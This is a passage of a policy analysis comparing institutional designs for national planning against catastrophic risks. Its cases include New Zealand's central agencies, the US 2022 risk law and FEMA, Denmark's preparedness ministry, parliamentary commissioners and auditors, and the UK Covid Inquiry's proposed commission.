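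The list has no entry for a nuclear or volcanic winter. The closest entries are armed conflict, which focuses on wars that New Zealand decides to join, and major trade disruption, which could follow from a distant war. New Zealand might be one of the better places to survive a nuclear winter because it is an island country that grows its own food, but under this system no agency has the specific task of planning for one.

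DPMC is also responsible for some of the risks itself. It coordinates work on terrorism, foreign interference and emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, and shares responsibility for major cyber incidents with an intelligence agency. It is therefore not a neutral judge when it compares these four risks with those of other agencies. The conflict is mild, though, because DPMC does not run hospitals or power stations.

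In 2024, the Royal Commission on Covid-19 called for a central agency function that would cover pandemics and other national risks. This was the first of its 39 recommendations, which RNZ's *What are the recommendations of the Covid-19 inquiry?* (2024) lists in full. The function would have access to modelling and would write a pandemic plan for the whole government. A group of chief executives and a committee of ministers would oversee agencies' readiness.

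NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned's second report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), covers a later period and similarly concludes that a stronger strategic function in the centre of government would help future governments prepare and change course. The Commission suggested placing this function in either DPMC or the Treasury, according to 1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026). The Treasury's influence does not depend on a prime minister's personal interest.

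In July 2026 the government responded to both reports by making the Ministry of Health responsible for coordinating pandemic preparedness. DPMC kept a looser role as steward of the whole resilience system. The government counted all 63 of the reports' recommendations as accepted in some form, but it accepted only 21 in full. It accepted six in part and 36 "in principle", which often meant doing something different from what the Commission had proposed. It also declined to set formal expectations for chief executives on pandemic preparedness.

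*Government response to Covid19 investigation* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the ministry now coordinates strategy before a pandemic, leads the response during one, and coordinates work across government to carry out the Commission's recommendations. The health minister oversees that last task. This makes it clearer whom to blame than under British co-leadership, but it also means that the ministry will be reporting on its own progress.

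The government's own account of what went wrong in the pandemic is an argument against this choice. In the National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), health minister Simeon Brown stressed the Commission's finding that decision makers had not given enough weight to jobs, businesses and everyday life alongside the health response. A health ministry is not an obvious place to correct that, because it has expertise on disease but no particular expertise on school closures or business failures, and no authority over the departments that do. DPMC's stewardship could make up for this if it includes the power to reject a plan.

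Central departments also tend to build teams for a single task. In March 2023 DPMC set up a unit to coordinate the government's dealings with the Commission's first phase. It finished its work in January 2025, two months after the first report and a year and a half before the government's response. The unit had done its job, but preparing for a pandemic that might be forty years away requires staff who remain after the inquiry into the last one ends.

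### The American law of 2022

The United States has gone furthest in writing the assessment of extreme risks into law. Four senators introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed a version that December as part of a defence bill. The text is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, with no minimum number of deaths. It limits existential risk to human extinction, which excludes a permanent collapse that some people survive.

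The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster agency, lead the assessment. They must coordinate with senior representatives of sixteen named groups of officials, from the President's national security adviser to the heads of NASA and the Geological Survey. They must also consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

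The report to Congress must give expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must do the same for the most worrying individual threats where feasible, and list other threats even if they are very unlikely. It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and explain what prevented a better assessment. Congress asked for separate figures at the far end of the scale, where the British register has a single wide band.

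The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, as first introduced, would have created something much closer to a central risk body.

| | Bill, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the assessment | The President, supported by a committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the FEMA Administrator |
| Standing body | A committee of agencies, co-chaired by the President's representative and a FEMA deputy | None |
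| Intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence on the committee, and a review of early warning | Director not on the list, and no such review |
| Repeat assessments | Not required | Every ten years |
| Plan to keep civilians alive | Within a year | No deadline |
| Report on whether government itself could keep working | Required | Not required |

The move from the White House to Homeland Security matters most. A committee chaired by the President's representative can call in the Defense Department and expect an answer. The Secretary of Homeland Security is one cabinet member among many, and under the U.S. Code the law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The law therefore requires a report without giving anyone the power to act on it.

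On the other hand, the law requires the assessment to recur, which the original bill did not. But the interval is ten years, and the threats from new technologies could change completely in that time. The first report was due in December 2023 and the next is due in December 2033, so none is due during the presidential terms that begin in January 2025 and January 2029.

The civilian plan is the most concrete part of the law. Homeland Security must add an annex to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans, explaining how it would meet people's basic needs in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that power, transport, water, health care and communications may have failed, that state and local governments are largely out of action, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. These assumptions are much harsher than those in ordinary disaster planning, and they fit a nuclear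 winter or an engineered pandemic reasonably well.

However, the law sets no deadline for adding the annex. FEMA must hold an exercise to test the plan within a year after the annex is added, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Because both deadlines depend on when the annex is added, the department can delay the whole sequence indefinitely without missing a deadline.

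### RAND's assessment and what followed

Homeland Security commissioned the analysis from the research organisation RAND, which published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. The report covers the six threats that the law gives as examples, with artificial intelligence as the emerging technology. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of human activity rather than volcanoes or asteroids.

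Using a contractor was sensible because it gave the department expertise it lacked and made the findings somewhat more independent of the government. But much of the knowledge stayed outside government when the contract ended. A standing team could have updated the estimates and asked departments what they had done about them. Instead, the law left the follow-up to an agency whose own future was soon in doubt.

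In January 2025 President Trump ordered a full review of FEMA and, at about the same time, dismissed every member of the advisory council that Congress had created for the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) reports that then-Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem co-chaired the review and repeated the President's calls to eliminate FEMA in its existing form. The 2022 law puts the Secretary and the head of FEMA in charge of the assessment, so one of the two officials responsible for it was calling for the elimination of the other's agency as it then existed.

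The review council approved its final report in May 2026. It recommended moving staff out of Washington and reducing their number. Press reports had earlier described a proposal to cut the workforce by half. The other main recommendations concern disaster grants, flood insurance and the criteria for declaring a major disaster, which are important after a hurricane but have little to do with extreme risks. The council wanted to phase in its changes over two or three years, so FEMA will probably be reorganising for much of the time before the next assessment.

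### Two American units after January 2025

Two smaller American units, the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the Strategic Futures Group, allow a rougher but more direct test of what a change of government can do. Congress created the first by statute in late December 2022, while the second, a team of intelligence analysts, had no statute of its own.

Congress put the pandemic office into law so that the next president could not remove it simply by reorganising staff. President Obama's staff had set up a team for global health security in the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018 President Trump's national security adviser merged it into another team. Critics called this a closure, while a former official who had led the merged team argued that the work had continued. President Biden restored the separate team in 2021,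 and the pandemic office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired military doctor.

The statute kept the office in existence, but in 2025 the new Trump administration left it without a director and with almost no staff. This did not require repealing the statute, because a president can empty an office by not appointing anyone to it. Gerald Parker, who led work on biosecurity and pandemics at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025.

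The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on how the world might change over the next two decades. American intelligence analysts had published an edition roughly every four years since 1997, around the start of a presidential term. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that the group would close as part of a large cut to her office. Her office justified the closure by saying that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards for analysis and promoted a political agenda. It did not publish the draft, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

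The Strategic Futures Group produced its reports under presidents of both parties for many years, which suggests that custom can protect a unit for a long time, but a single director was able to shut the group down. The comparison with the pandemic office suggests that a statute helps mainly after a unit has been emptied or shut down. A later president can fill a vacant office within a week, whereas someone would first have to decide to re-create the Strategic Futures Group.

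Two cases under one president are weak evidence about such units in general. The administration was cutting many parts of government at the time, and a different president might have left both units alone. But the cases show that neither a statute nor a long record is enough by itself to protect a unit. Congress could write stronger protections into law, such as a minimum staff, a deadline for naming a director, or a hold on money for something the president wants until the post is filled. A president could resist these too, but would have to do so more openly.

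### A ministry of its own

A government can also create a full ministry for this work. A ministry has its own budget, a permanent staff and a minister to argue for it in cabinet, and journalists notice if a government abolishes it. But its minister ranks equally with the others. A minister for preparedness who wants a better pandemic plan has to persuade the health minister to write one, whereas a team in the prime minister's department can at least imply that the prime minister wants it.

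Denmark took this approach in August 2024, when Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen created a Ministry of Resilience and Preparedness during a reshuffle. The new ministry took over the national emergency management agency from the defence ministry and brought together cyber security work that several authorities had shared. It was created mainly because of concerns about Russia, sabotage and cyberattacks, so it covered national emergencies in general, and extreme risks were at most a small part of its work.

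Denmark kept its version of lead departments alongside the new ministry. Under its principle of sector responsibility, the authority responsible for a function in normal times is also responsible for it in a crisis. The health authorities therefore remained responsible for pandemics, and the new ministry was to set requirements, coordinate and press other authorities to prepare. Its role resembles that of the British Cabinet Office, but it lacks that office's closeness to the head of government.

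A ministry is not necessarily more permanent either. A Danish prime minister can create, merge or rename ministries without passing a law, which is how the preparedness ministry was created in a single day. Its protection is political, because closing it would mean taking a job from a minister, probably from a coalition partner, and explaining why preparedness no longer deserved its own minister. This gives it more protection than a small unit in the Cabinet Office has, but a new coalition redistributes the ministries anyway.

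The United States tried a much larger version after the September 2001 attacks, combining 22 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA, previously an independent agency whose head dealt directly with the White House, became one part of a department concerned mainly with terrorism. After the poor federal response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress passed a law to restore some of FEMA's standing. Extreme risks could similarly lose priority inside a preparedness ministry, where floods and cyberattacks would take up most of the minister's time.

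A ministry would also have trouble ranking risks fairly. One that runs the emergency services has a reason to favour spending on response, even where preventing a disaster would be cheaper, and other ministers would see its ranking as a bid for money. Disagreements would go to the prime minister or the finance minister, who would need their own advisers to settle them. A country with a preparedness ministry might therefore still want a small team at the centre of government to rank risks.

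## A commissioner, auditor or committee answering to Parliament

The main reason to put oversight of extreme risks under Parliament is that closing a parliamentary office normally takes a vote, and ministers can't edit its reports. A prime minister can close a unit in their own department without asking anyone. The disadvantage is that the officials who write pandemic plans and buy fuel reserves work for ministers and don't have to follow the parliamentary office's recommendations.

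The job could go to a commissioner with a small staff, to an existing audit office or to a committee of legislators. Other countries could copy any of the bodies below, although only the House of Lords committee focused mainly on extreme risks.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can demand | What happens to its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's environment commissioner | Governor-General, on the House of Representatives' recommendation | Parliament | Documents and sworn testimony, unless another law requires secrecy | They go to the House, and ministers need not reply |
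| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Welsh ministers | Welsh Government | Information from public bodies under review | Public bodies must follow recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so |
| New Zealand's Auditor-General | Governor-General, on the House's recommendation | Parliament, plus fees from audited bodies | Documents and answers from public bodies | They go to the House, and nobody has to act |
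| US Government Accountability Office | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Agency records, with limits on intelligence | Agencies must tell Congress what they will do |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament | Parliament | Information from ministers | The government has tended to adopt them |
| House of Lords committee on extreme risks | House of Lords | Parliament | Evidence from witnesses, but it can't compel ministers | The government replies by custom |

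### New Zealand's environment commissioner

New Zealand has had a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment since 1987. Under the *Environment Act 1986*, the commissioner serves a renewable five-year term, can't be an MP, and needs the Speaker's permission to take other paid work. While Parliament is in session, the Governor-General can remove a commissioner only at the House's request, and only for misconduct, neglect of duty, bankruptcy or inability to do the job. Nobody can cut the commissioner's salary during the term. The rest of the office's money comes from Parliament's ordinary budget votes, so a government with a majority could still leave the office short of staff.

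The commissioner can investigate almost anything that damages the environment, review the whole system of agencies that manages it, and question people under oath. Refusing to cooperate without a lawful excuse is an offence, but the maximum fine is only NZ$1,000. Bad publicity probably deters a government department more than the fine does.

Ministers have taken some of the advice and ignored some. In 2017 the then commissioner, Jan Wright, recommended a climate law on the British model, with an independent commission to advise on targets. Parliament passed such a law in 2019, but campaigners and political parties had also wanted one, so it is hard to tell how much difference Wright's report made. In 2019 Wright's successor, Simon Upton, advised the government to stop letting emitters plant trees instead of cutting their fossil-fuel emissions, but the government continued to allow it.

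The office has been better at surviving than at making policy stable. Upton is a former National Party minister, but a Labour prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, signed the New Zealand Gazette's *Reappointment of Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment* (2022), for a term that runs to October 2027. On 1 July 2026 a new law abolished the Ministry for the Environment and left the commissioner in place. But farmers and rural communities were telling Upton that the government's "lurching, stop-start approach" put them off improving their land, according to the RMLA's *PCE annual report for the year ended 30 June 2025*, a notice from the country's resource management lawyers. An office can therefore last for decades while the policies it comments on keep changing, which would be a concern for a body meant to keep long projects going.

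### A commissioner for extreme risks

Boyd and Wilson modelled their 2021 proposal on this office. Their commissioner would be chosen for their understanding of extreme risks, report to Parliament at fixed intervals, and have funding guaranteed by law. The commissioner could also help departments with their long-term insights briefings, which each departmental chief executive must publish at least every three years, independently of ministers. Boyd and Wilson expected those briefings to need outside help because New Zealand has few think tanks or large companies that study the distant future.

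They were still making the case in November 2025, when *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) listed a commissioner or a chief risk officer among the reforms that would protect planning from short election cycles. The paper also reported that most New Zealanders supported these kinds of reforms. In the underlying survey of 1,012 adults, about 60 per cent supported a dedicated commission or agency. That is encouraging, but people can support a new agency in a survey without giving anything up, and the question didn't ask them to choose between a parliamentary commissioner and a unit beside the prime minister.

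A fuel crisis then gave the proposal more urgency. American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 began a conflict that soon closed the Strait of Hormuz. New Zealand imports essentially all its refined fuel, from refineries in South Korea and Singapore that get crude oil through the strait. Within days petrol reached NZ$3 a litre and filling stations began to run out.

In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (15 April 2026), Boyd and Wilson praised officials for publishing a list of national risks but pointed out that it gave no likelihoods, worked scenarios or current plans. They suggested a commissioner or chief risk officer as an independent check. Two weeks later they set out the idea more fully in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026), and in May a press release, Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, repeated the call.

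In 2021, Boyd and Wilson wanted one entity both to design the national strategy and to oversee it. The "Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk" proposed in 2026 would have a narrower job. It would oversee the national risk assessment, challenge its assumptions, make sure it included global catastrophic risks and check whether the public had a real say. Boyd and Wilson also want assessors to ask how each past crisis could have been worse, for example if Covid-19 had been far more lethal. An outsider is better suited to ask this, because officials who have just got through a crisis have little reason to ask it about their own performance. The narrower job is a better design, but someone else would have to handle ranking and coordination.

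Boyd and Wilson call the fuel crisis an institutional failure because the government knew about the risk. They had identified it in 2023, and the foreign ministry modelled a closure of the strait in July 2025, but the national fuel plan didn't come out until that November. The criticism is fair, but it isn't obvious that a commissioner would have changed the outcome. In 2024 the minister responsible, Shane Jones, cancelled an $84 million fuel-security measure as too expensive and acknowledged in the same document that the country would stay vulnerable until at least 2028, according to the news site interest.co.nz.

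So Jones already knew the main thing a commissioner would have reported. A commissioner could have started a public argument in 2024 about whether the saving was worth the risk, but might have lost it, since the budget was tight and the coalition had promised not to raise fuel taxes. The case for the office then depends on the chance that ministers will decide differently when they have to defend a decision in public. That seems plausible for fuel, which voters buy every week, but less so for a volcanic winter.

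The political opportunity may also have been short. The business ministry's *Global supply update* (MBIE, 2026) notes that by 17 June the United States and Iran had signed an agreement that reopened the strait. The 2026 proposals also describe the commissioner's duties but don't settle how the commissioner would be appointed and funded or what access they would have to secret material, so the environment commissioner remains the closest model.

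### The Welsh commissioner

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has a long-term focus but, unlike the New Zealand model, isn't an office of the legislature. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the office. The first commissioner started work in February 2016, under a 2015 law that set sustainable development duties for 44 public bodies. The commissioner's main task is to help those bodies meet the duties and check whether they do.

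The Welsh office is stronger in one respect than New Zealand's environment commissioner, who has nothing like its comply-or-explain rule. Public bodies in Wales must publish a response to the office's recommendations, but they can decline one if they have a good reason or prefer another course. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) therefore goes a little too far in describing the recommendations as binding.

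The Welsh office has said very little about catastrophic risk. Jones and colleagues, who assessed it in its early years, saw no sign that it was considering such risks, and Boyd and Wilson later found almost nothing about them on its website. The mandate is probably the reason. The law is about sustainable development, and the Welsh government has no control over defence or foreign policy. A commissioner told to look after future generations will naturally spend their time on housing, transport and carbon emissions, where public bodies make decisions every month. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that any such institution be explicitly instructed to consider existential risks from technology. A New Zealand law would need similar wording, because otherwise the commissioner could easily end up duplicating the environment commissioner's work.

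### The Auditor-General

Using an existing office would avoid much of the work of setting up a new one. Gluckman and Bardsley argued in *Uncertain but inevitable* that countries need to rethink how they prepare for high-impact risks, and they wanted New Zealand's Auditor-General to oversee national risk assessment. They worried that risks would not be identified or communicated, that assessors would be biased, and that politics would get in the way. Outside review of the risk register would help with all of these, because an auditor doesn't have to defend a department's budget or please a minister. The Auditor-General already has wide powers to get documents, serves a single term of up to seven years, and reports to Parliament.

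The Auditor-General's report on the Covid-19 response is good evidence for this proposal. Auditors discovered the long gaps between the Hazard Risk Board's meetings and the lack of regular checks on pandemic plans. An outside academic could hardly have found these problems. But the report came out in 2022, too late to help with Covid-19. The same auditors could have asked for the plans in 2018, and under Gluckman and Bardsley's proposal doing so would have been part of their job.

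Boyd and Wilson object that risk would be one function among many in an office whose main business is checking accounts, and that auditors would have to learn several new disciplines. They also think that Gluckman and Bardsley's focus on what is "inevitable" leaves out the worst risks, including nuclear war and advanced AI. A better mandate would fix this gap in scope. It would be harder to ensure that risk gets enough attention, because a small team of risk auditors would compete for staff and money with the thousands of annual audits that the law requires.

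### What American auditors found in a risk index

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently did something close to what Gluckman and Bardsley have in mind. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), published in September, reviews the National Risk Index, which FEMA uses to compare the danger from natural hazards in every American county. The index combines the average yearly loss from 18 hazards with measures of how vulnerable each community is and how well it could cope. A senator and a member of the House asked for the review, which took about twenty months.

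The auditors compared FEMA's work with international risk standards and the federal government's own rules on information quality. They approved of much of it, including a careful process for checking data, but found that FEMA gave local planners little help in using the results. After a public consultation in 2023, FEMA drew up a list of 152 items to address, and by April 2025 it had completed 14.

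The most serious finding concerned FEMA's switch in late 2025 to a Census Bureau product for its data on social vulnerability. FEMA officials said they switched "to better align with administration priorities". A FEMA working group had earlier rejected the product as unsuitable, partly because it might make vulnerable places look safer than they were. The switch changed the vulnerability values of more than half of counties, but FEMA never tested how it affected the overall risk scores.

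An outsider reading the published index would probably have missed this. The auditors found it because they could read internal documents and interview officials, and they could explain why it mattered because they understood the method. This is strong evidence that an audit office can examine a risk assessment in technical depth, something Boyd and Wilson doubted.

GAO made three recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security accepted two and promised to act by the end of 2027. It rejected the third, which was to test how sensitive the results are to changes in data or method and publish the findings. The department said it had already done such a test and planned no further updates to the index. GAO replied that comparing counties' vulnerability values is not the same as testing the risk scores, and kept its recommendation. The department also contradicted itself by promising to collect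 users' opinions as it made "regular updates" to the same data.

The auditors couldn't do much more than that. US law requires an agency to tell Congress in writing what it will do about a recommendation, but the agency can answer that it will do nothing. FEMA built the index for natural hazards, and GAO assessed whether FEMA had done that well, without asking whether the country needed a comparable index for pandemics or nuclear war. Auditors can raise such questions, but they usually need a standard to audit against. For extreme risks, a legislature would first have to write one, such as a rule that the national assessment must cover every risk that could kill a tenth of humanity.

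### Finland's permanent committee

Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993. Its 17 members are MPs from all parties, in proportion to their seats. The government sends parliament a report on the country's future about every four years, and the committee writes the reply. Between these reports it chooses its own subjects. It is also responsible for following the effects of new technology.

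The committee has little formal power over laws or policy, but Jones and colleagues judge that it has had substantial influence, because the government has tended to adopt its replies. They think it has lasted because it had support from all parties at the start and never had enough power to provoke a serious attack. More powerful offices for future generations in Israel and Hungary didn't last in their original form. The committee's members also have an advantage over an outside commissioner, because they are colleagues of the people they want to persuade and some may later become ministers.

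The Finnish committee has influenced the government's thinking about the future, but Jones and colleagues found no explicit work by it on global catastrophic or existential risk. MPs choose subjects that interest them, so a committee that is free to set its own agenda can leave out a risk such as nuclear winter for decades.

### The Lords inquiry of 2021

The House of Lords committee, by contrast, worked on extreme risks for about a year, reported in December 2021 and then ceased to exist. Its members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who has written about existential risk for many years. Members of the Lords don't face elections, so the committee also avoided the short terms and lack of expertise that are common problems with committees of politicians. Boyd and Wilson raise both problems about New Zealand's Parliament, which is elected every three years and whose MPs, they say, have traditionally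 made too little use of expert advice.

Clement-Jones (2023), a member of the committee, recalled its main findings when they were debated in January 2023 (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*). The government rarely looked more than two years ahead, assessed risks one at a time and had a culture of secrecy that kept experts from checking its work. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

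The minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, told the Lords that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations in whole or in part. She said that the committee's work and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering had informed changes to the classified risk assessment, which now looked mainly at the next five years. But the government declined to create the committee's proposed office for preparedness and resilience, and said it would strengthen the lead-department model instead. The committee's idea of a chief risk officer for government is a separate design.

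The pattern is fairly easy to explain, because ministers give up little by adopting a better method, while an independent office would take away some of their control. Neville-Rolfe apologised for the delay, as the debate took place more than a year after the report. By then the committee no longer existed, whereas a permanent one could have called ministers back and asked what they had done.

For Britain, Jones and colleagues recommend an informal cross-party group, followed later by a permanent joint committee of both Houses. The committee would check every government bill against the interests of future generations, much as an existing joint committee does for human rights. It would combine some of the Lords' expertise with the authority of elected MPs. But checking every bill would create a lot of routine work, and most extreme risks don't originate in legislation.

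### Secret files and unanswered reports

Any of these bodies would be outside the government, which holds the most sensitive information. A law copied from the Environment Act would make that information hard to obtain. The environment commissioner can override civil servants' general secrecy duties, but not those imposed by most other laws, and intelligence staff have secrecy duties of their own. A commissioner for extreme risks with the same powers might be unable to find out why officials thought a biological attack was unlikely.

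Intelligence is essential for judging how likely an attack is, but it matters much less for judging whether the country could feed itself afterwards, which depends on fuel stocks, seed, fertiliser and transport. An outside office is therefore better suited to listing the country's vulnerabilities, whatever the cause of a disaster, as Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2026, than to ranking threats.

Parliament can also grant better access by law. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, appointed by the Governor-General on the House's recommendation, already has legal access to the intelligence agencies' records. A commissioner for extreme risks could have similar rights, with security clearance for a few staff and a secret annex to the public report. However, Parliament and the public would have to take some of the commissioner's conclusions on trust.

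Making departments act is harder. A legislature could give its watchdog the power to issue orders, but the watchdog would then share responsibility for the results and could no longer judge them independently. The usual alternative is to require ministers by law to reply to the watchdog's reports. In England, the environment secretary had to respond when the environmental watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), reported on environmental inspections, and did so in Defra's *Government response to the OEP review* (2025).

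A government with a duty to reply to recommendations may accept or reject them. In July 2026 the government largely accepted the Office for Environmental Protection's recommendations on progress towards environmental targets, according to the watchdog's *Government largely accepts recommendations in OEP’s EIP progress report*. The watchdog's Professor McDonald warned, however, that ministers still had to choose whether to meet the targets. After a parliamentary committee made 37 recommendations on housebuilding and nature in November 2025, the government rejected several of them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government rejects several select committee recommendations on housebuilding and nature*.

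A refusal is still useful if it comes with reasons and someone can question them. This is the best argument for Boyd and Wilson's combination of a commissioner and a select committee. The commissioner would have the time and expertise to read a pandemic plan, and the committee could ask the minister in public why it was out of date. Under New Zealand's environment law, a select committee can already ask for the environment commissioner's staff to advise it, and the House can order the commissioner to hold an inquiry with the powers of a formal commission. A new law could add a deadline for the minister's reply and require a hearing on it. But governing parties often hold most of the seats on a committee, so the pressure on a minister would depend partly on whether government MPs were willing to embarrass their own side.

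## An independent statutory commission

A select committee puts little pressure on a minister if the government's own MPs control it. An independent statutory commission depends less on those MPs' goodwill, because the law sets its timetable. The act that creates its board of experts lists the questions the board must answer and sets deadlines for its reports and for ministers' replies. Members serve fixed terms, so a minister who dislikes a report usually has to wait before replacing the people who wrote it.

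Ministers usually appoint the members and provide the budget, which makes the commission an arm's-length body rather than an office of Parliament. A board can include both an epidemiologist and an electrical engineer, while a single commissioner has to hire or borrow people with that knowledge. But board members have to agree on the wording of what they publish, so a group of part-time professors may work more slowly than one determined commissioner and soften its criticism more.

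Fixed reporting dates are probably the commission's most useful feature for extreme risks. A commission that has to report every three years on volcanic winter will do so even in a year full of storms and strikes, and ministers will have to reply in writing, although the commission can't make them act.

### The Covid inquiry's proposal

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed a body of this kind in July 2024, as the last of ten recommendations in its first report, *Module 1 Report*. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, introduced the proposal with the words "Lastly and most importantly" in a statement on the report.

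The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave the body four duties, all concerning "whole-system" emergencies such as pandemics and national power cuts. It would advise the British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on their planning. It would assess how well prepared the whole country was, and recommend what capacity and capabilities it needed. It would also consult charities, community groups and local directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people.

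The Cabinet Office would still have ranked the risks, such as a pandemic against a power cut. The commission would have checked whether the country was ready for them. The commission would therefore have been an adviser and overseer rather than a full central risk body, although recommending capabilities would have involved some judgement about which risks mattered most.

Legislation takes time, so the inquiry recommended that the government set up an interim version without a statute within 12 months, which would have let the work start by July 2025. But ministers could have closed the interim body as easily as they created it, so it would have published its early reports when it was easiest to close.

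Hallett explained the reasoning in a letter to the government in March 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had concluded that Britain's systems failed "in large part" because no single, permanent body gave independent advice, assessed preparedness and recommended what the country needed. This is hard to test because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. New Zealand's experience supports the part about assessment, since nobody there regularly checked whether pandemic plans were up to date. The part about advice is weaker, because Britain had standing committees of scientists before 2020 and still planned mainly for influenza. A new permanent board could easily come to share the assumptions of the officials it worked with. To guard against this, the inquiry separately recommended red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan.

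The recommendation also left much of the design open, including who would appoint the members, whether the body would publish its advice and whether ministers would have to respond to it. Another recommendation would have addressed part of this by requiring each government to report to its legislature at least every three years on the recommendations it had received, whether it had accepted them and what progress it had made.

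### From a statutory body to expert panels

In its first response, in January 2025, the government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. It agreed that independent advice and assessment were "an essential component" of the system, but wanted more time to find the right way to provide them, and said it would always remain responsible for policy and for allocating resources (UK Government, 2025). *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) points out that the government praised red teams without mentioning the inquiry's condition that they come from outside the civil service.

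The body the inquiry proposed would have had no power over policy or money, so the point about responsibility doesn't apply to it. Ministers may instead have worried that a body with a legal duty to recommend capabilities would regularly tell the public what the government had decided not to buy.

A week later a minister told the House of Lords that the government was setting up eight expert advisory groups to counter groupthink (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The groups now review the national risk assessment, and the government wanted the experts to set their own agendas. But a group could correct the estimated death toll of a pandemic without seeing the plan for dealing with one, so the groups were not a substitute for the proposed body.

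In a letter in March, Hallett put the government's word "mechanism" in quotation marks and asked for a clear plan with a timetable. On 8 July 2025, ten days before the inquiry's deadline for the interim body, the government agreed that its plans needed more independent scrutiny but did not think this required a new statutory body. It pointed out that the National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament, and the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee already provided some scrutiny.

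For the rest, it promised a series of expert panels. The Cabinet Office would instruct the UK Resilience Academy, a training organisation for emergency planners that the government had launched that April, to convene a panel on one whole-system risk, chaired by a specialist in that risk from outside government. The panel would read the plans, interview key officials and send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The government would then publish the panel's conclusions and report what it had done about them, leaving out anything classified. The academy would repeat the process for each whole-system risk in turn.

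| | The inquiry's proposed body | The government's panels |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the work | Nobody needs to, because the duties are in law | The Cabinet Office, through the UK Resilience Academy |
| Who chooses the members | Left to the future law | Not specified, but the chair must come from outside government |
| What it covers | The state of preparedness across the UK, and what capabilities the country needs | The plans for one risk at a time |
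| What the public sees | Left to the future law | Conclusions, recommendations and the government's actions, subject to secrecy |
| Who can end the work | Parliament, once it has passed the law | Ministers, without a vote |

The panels have two advantages. Their publication rule is clearer than anything in the inquiry's recommendation, and the government has promised to show its response next to the criticism. They can also bring in better specialists. A panel on power cuts can consist of people who have run electricity grids, while a permanent board of eight or ten would probably have at most one such member.

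The weaknesses come from the same arrangement. Each panel examines only one risk, so no panel can judge whether the country is overprepared for one disaster and badly underprepared for another. The Cabinet Office helps to write the plans for these risks and also decides when to have them examined, so an official with a weak plan has an incentive to suggest that the panel start with something else. Each panel disbands once it has reported, and nobody with the same knowledge and independence is responsible for checking a year later whether the department did what it promised.

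The panels could also take a long time to cover every plan. The government has not said publicly how many it would run each year. If the academy ran two a year and the classified assessment contained ten whole-system risks, each plan would get an outside review every five years. The inquiry wanted the government to reassess its whole emergency strategy at least every three years.

### One pilot by spring 2026

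The panels were supposed to start work in April 2026, after a trial in the second half of 2025. The trial took place in December, and the Scottish Government took part. Its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) states that outside experts carried out a structured review and produced recommendations and a report.

On 10 April 2026 a member of Parliament asked which preparedness plans the academy had examined in the past year. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, answered for the Cabinet Office ten days later without naming any. The minister described the pilot as preparation for "launching the full programme", so the programme had apparently not started. The government had also begun to call the programme an "independent assurance programme". Twenty-one months after the inquiry's report, Britain had therefore held one trial review and had no permanent body.

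A delay of a few months is ordinary for a new programme and doesn't prove that ministers want to bury it. But if a statute had required the first report by April 2026, missing that date would have broken the law, and somebody could have taken the government to court. Without that requirement, it was up to an MP or a peer to ask about the report.

The government's method of recording progress makes the outcome harder to see. The Cabinet Office's web page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) includes a public dashboard, which officials redesigned in November 2026. The guide to the earlier version, the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard User Guide*, lists only two statuses for a recommendation, "open" if work is under way and "closed" if the government has fully implemented it. Neither covers a recommendation that the government has rejected.

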